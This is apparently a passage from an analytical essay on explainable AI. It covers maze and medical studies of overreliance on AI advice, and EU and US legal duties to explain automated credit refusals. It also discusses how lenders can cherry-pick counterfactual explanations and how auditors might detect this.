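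Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved in pilot tests. The explanation highlighted a path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on the AI. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and appeared to increase accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but took more work to follow. People who received them accepted wrong answers more often than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as those who had no explanation. This is evidence against the competence account, at least for mazes, because an explanation that people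 found hard to use did not increase their reliance on the AI.

Overreliance fell further when the mistake was easier to see. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, with 114 people, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance. These experiments support the effort account, since people relied less on wrong answers both when checking took less effort and when being correct earned them more.

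It also suggests why earlier experiments often found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe one in which people answered questions about a passage with the help of a written explanation. Reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so it saved them little. In another experiment, forcing people to engage with the problem, for example by delaying the explanation, reduced overreliance but also made them reject more of the AI's correct answers.

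The maze explanations make an answer easier to check than LIME scores or heat maps do. A complete path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and a path through a wall proves that the suggested route is wrong. A heat map centred on the lungs does not prove that the patient has pneumonia. One centred on the collarbones gives clinicians a reason to ignore the prediction, but they must then diagnose the patient alone, which is the work the AI was meant to reduce. The researchers also wrote the maze explanations themselves and made them accurate, whereas a post-hoc explanation of a real model can be wrong. The results therefore support explanations that let people verify an answer easily, which few standard methods do.

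### Reviews and later trials

Reviews of medical studies do not show that explanations have a general effect on doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* concludes that the effect varies with the type of explanation. Heat maps and similar attributions were the most common type, with 37 studies. Doctors generally liked them and said they understood them, but the more rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5 percent of cases when working alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with SmoothGrad maps as well. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and when the maps led doctors to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31 percent of the time.

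*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, likewise reports that systematic reviews have not found that explanations consistently improve trust or decisions. It adds that some people in a workplace may follow AI too readily while others ignore its good advice. An explanation that raises or lowers everyone's trust would help one group and harm the other.

Accuracy averaged over all cases can hide this problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that when an AI is more accurate than its users, they can improve their results by following it blindly. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge the AI, researchers need to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

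*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after they received both a heat map and a yes-or-no decision from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students, who had less training, gained a similar amount when the AI was right (13.0 points) but lost more when it was wrong (9.6 points). Because the final answers came after both kinds of feedback, these figures do not isolate the effect of the heat map.

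*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, so experience gave only partial protection. The study measured the effect of suggestions rather than explanations, but it indicates how much harm an explanation would have to offset.

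The same review raises the concern that language models' fluent, assured text may convey more confidence than their answers deserve. It calls this plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. The maze and reading experiments suggest that the effort of checking will matter here too. Checking a long written argument may take as much work as answering the original question. A doctor could verify a short quotation from the patient's record in seconds if given its location, but the quotation would show only that the record supports the answer, not how the model produced it.

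## Legal duties to explain a credit decision

Someone refused credit can only respond to the decision, unlike the clinicians, who could set the model's prediction aside and diagnose the patient themselves. The law determines how much the lender must tell her about the decision.

### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer (CK in court documents) a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

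The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In CK's case, one company calculated the score and another refused the contract. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises an earlier ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

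Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company supplied nothing more, and the city authorities responsible for enforcement took no action. CK went to another court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

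The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and clearly enough for her to understand the decision and contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Austrian court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if CK's personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the score disclosed to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company must explain the difference too.

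The words "actually applied" seem to rule out some post-hoc explanations. A surrogate that reproduces most of a model's decisions using different features describes a procedure that the company did not apply. A true counterfactual fits the judgment better because it describes how the company's model behaves. But the judgment does not specify how many counterfactuals a company must give or how to choose them.

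Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that the Austrian court still has to decide CK's case.

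### The right in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, confirms in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score.

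Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

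An applicant may have trouble using Article 86 before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model has that status yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The Omnibus does not resolve this disagreement.

A transitional rule may be a more lasting obstacle. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to private operators only if they later significantly change the system's design. Read literally, this rule would let a bank keep using its present model after 2027 without having to explain its decisions under Article 86. The GDPR right has no such exemption, so it remains more dependable for applicants like CK.

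### Specific reasons under American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must either state the reasons or tell her that she can request them. It cannot simply reply that she failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

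The commentary describes two ways to find the main reasons and allows others that give similar results. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the choice of comparison group changes which reason comes first.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
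|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Credit history | 20 | 28 | 22 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is 8 points short on credit history and 2 on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 6 points short on income and 2 on credit history. SHAP scores similarly depend on the choice of background data. A lender that uses only two factors would probably report both, but if it uses thirty and reports four, the choice of comparison group could determine whether the applicant is told about a particular factor.

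In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the circular remains in force.

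### One refusal, three true explanations

Neither the European nor the American rules stop a lender from choosing among several true explanations. Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of income and three points for every year in their current job, subtracts six points for women, and approves anyone with at least 35 points. A woman who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for two years gets 30 + 6 − 6 = 30 points, so the bank refuses her.

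| Single change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €35,000 instead of €30,000 | 35 | Approved |
| Four years in the job instead of two | 36 | Approved |
| Man instead of woman | 36 | Approved |

All three counterfactuals are valid, and the bank reports the one about income. The advice is accurate and useful, because she will get the loan if her pay rises by €5,000. But a man with the same work history needs to earn only €29,000. Nothing in the letter would lead her to suspect this, so she does not learn that she has grounds to contest the refusal.

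The bank could defend its choice with a reasonable-sounding rule. If it prefers explanations that change the fewest features, the three explanations tie. If it prefers the smallest change relative to how much each feature usually varies, the ranking depends on the scales used. With scales of €10,000 for income, five years for time in the job, and one for sex, the changes measure 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, so the change of sex ranks last. The bank could also say that it reports only what applicants can act on, which is sensible for advice but always leaves out the counterfactual that would reveal sex discrimination.

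### When lender and applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purposes in adversarial settings such as credit decisions, because the lender and the applicant have opposed interests and the lender chooses among many valid explanations.

Lenders and applicants only sometimes have opposed interests in an explanation. A bank that refuses a reliable borrower because of a mistyped income loses business, so both sides gain if the explanation exposes the mistake. Their interests conflict when the explanation might reveal discrimination or a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet went to court rather than tell CK more about her score, even though the contract was worth only €10 a month.

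There is good evidence that many explanations are available for a single decision. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues report that a common type of black-box model has more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The figure may overstate the choice if many of these counterfactuals differ only slightly, such as by a few euros of income. A lender can also influence the explanation by choosing the model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. On a set of medical records, two models made the same prediction in 94 percent of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could be quite different even in those cases.

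Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision. This is convincing when the question is which feature mattered most, because the answer depends on how one measures importance. But more specific questions can have a single answer. In the example, changing only the applicant's sex reverses the decision, and this remains true whatever other explanations are available. The bank can mislead the applicant because it chooses which question to answer.

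Present law gives the lender this choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a true and understandable explanation but no particular method, and the commentary on Regulation B allows several ways to select reasons. But a regulator could remove this choice by specifying which questions a lender must answer. The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of current duties than as a claim about the limits of all post-hoc explanations.

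An explanation can help an applicant find errors even when the lender chose which explanation to give. If the letter says that an income of €35,000 would have been enough and she earns €38,000, she knows that the lender has the wrong figure. The GDPR also entitles her to see the data the lender holds about her, but the explanation tells her which of perhaps fifty entries to check first. In CK's case, the score did not match the refusal, which was a sign that something was wrong. Bordt and colleagues call post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings "either trivial or harmful", which seems too strong for cases like these.

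The same letter could do harm if the applicant took it as evidence that the bank had treated her fairly. A selected explanation can help her by revealing a mistake that the lender would also want to correct, but she cannot expect it to reveal discrimination.

### Detecting selection

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, ask whether an auditor could tell that a provider had selected a convenient explanation. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if the provider's real procedure ranks another one higher. The procedure includes the models and search methods considered, the ranking rule, and the tie-breaking rule. Suppose the bank's real procedure prefers the fewest changes and breaks ties by choosing the counterfactual its program finds first. If the program found the change of sex first, the bank is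 cherry-picking when it reports the income counterfactual instead.

The auditor sees only the procedure that the bank states. The bank can look at the candidate explanations, pick the one it likes and then state a rule that ranks it first. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, and it limits what an auditor can establish even with access to the code.

An auditor with full access to the stated procedure can rerun the code and check whether each reported counterfactual ranks first under the stated rule. Hinns and colleagues tested this on American census records with a random forest and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. Their hypothetical provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual, ten cases were enough to expose it. When it claimed to choose the one with the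 fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, and only 8 of the first 100 showed one. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43 percent chance of finding no discrepancy, and would need to check 36 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Finding a better-ranked counterfactual proves that the provider broke its stated rule. A search that finds none shows only that the reports fit that rule, because the provider may have tried other models, methods or rules without mentioning them.

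An auditor with partial access may know the method but not the model or the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds in 200 runs, half of which avoided the sensitive features, and averaged each run's results over the same 500 people. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, even though it had fewer features to work with. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so luck can matter more than the restriction. An auditor who compared only the quality of the explanations could easily mistake deliberate selection for ordinary variation.

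Refused applicants might pool their letters, or a journalist might collect them. Hinns and colleagues prove that if the bank could have used any model and any explanation method, the letters alone cannot show whether it cherry-picked its explanations. The letters can still contradict a more specific claim. For example, if the bank says its model is linear, it cannot truthfully tell one applicant that a higher income alone would have led to approval and another that a lower income alone would have.

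These experiments used one data set, one type of model and several versions of one program, so the rates may not apply to a real lender. They also measure whether an auditor can detect selection, which is harder than detecting the discrimination in the example. With access to the bank's model, an auditor could resubmit the woman's application as a man's and see the decision change. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly.

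### What regulators could require instead

The example shows what each alternative could reveal and what it would leave open.

| Requirement | What it could reveal about the bank | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed explanation | That changing sex reverses the decision, if the rules require that test | The lender still chooses the model |
| Access for an examiner | The six-point penalty | Whether the examiner has the time and skill to find less obvious faults |
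| Outcome testing | A lower approval rate for women | The cause, and the reason for any one refusal |
| Readable model | The penalty, written in the scoring rule | Whether the rule is fair, and any loss of accuracy |

Hinns and colleagues favour prescribing explanation methods agreed for each sector. The rules would set the search method, the ranking rule and the random seeds in advance, and would limit the search by number of steps, since a limit in seconds gives different results on different computers. This would remove most of the lender's freedom to choose among explanations, but the lender could still choose a model that looks good under the prescribed method. A dishonest lender could also design its model around a method it knows in advance, and such knowledge made the attacks on LIME and SHAP possible. A prescribed test of whether the model uses sex or ethnic origin would give applicants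 more relevant evidence than a general explanation, although it would not detect a model that uses other features as stand-ins.

Examiners with access to the model can query it themselves. Access to the code and training data would also let them look for manipulation, but Bordt and colleagues warn that this takes considerable staff and resources. The judgment in CK's case allows an authority or court to see trade secrets in an individual dispute, but does not provide for routine inspection. The Omnibus lets equality bodies obtain documentation about an AI system through the authority that supervises it, but the duty to prepare technical documentation for high-risk systems has been postponed until December 2027.

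Outcome testing would have exposed the race-only classifiers too, but it needs data on each applicant's group, and EU law strictly protects data on ethnic origin. The EU now allows lenders to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be adequate and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. It does not require lenders to run these tests. Even from a well-run test, the woman in the example would learn only that the bank approves fewer women, so she would still need an explanation of her own refusal.

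A readable model could resolve both questions. The bank's rule has three parts, and anyone who saw it would notice the six points. An applicant could also work out every counterfactual herself, so the bank would gain nothing by selecting one. But the model must also be public, and the judgment in CK's case does not require a lender to publish its formula. A lender with a longer rule would still have to explain the result in plain language. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

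Financial supervisors have received more permissive advice. *Managing Explanations* (2025), written by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, describes existing explanation techniques as inaccurate, unstable and capable of misleading, but suggests that supervisors could let banks use complex, hard-to-explain models if the models perform better and the banks manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it proposes safeguards such as limiting them to certain types of lending. These safeguards protect the bank against a model's mistakes about risk, but they do not give a refused applicant a better explanation.
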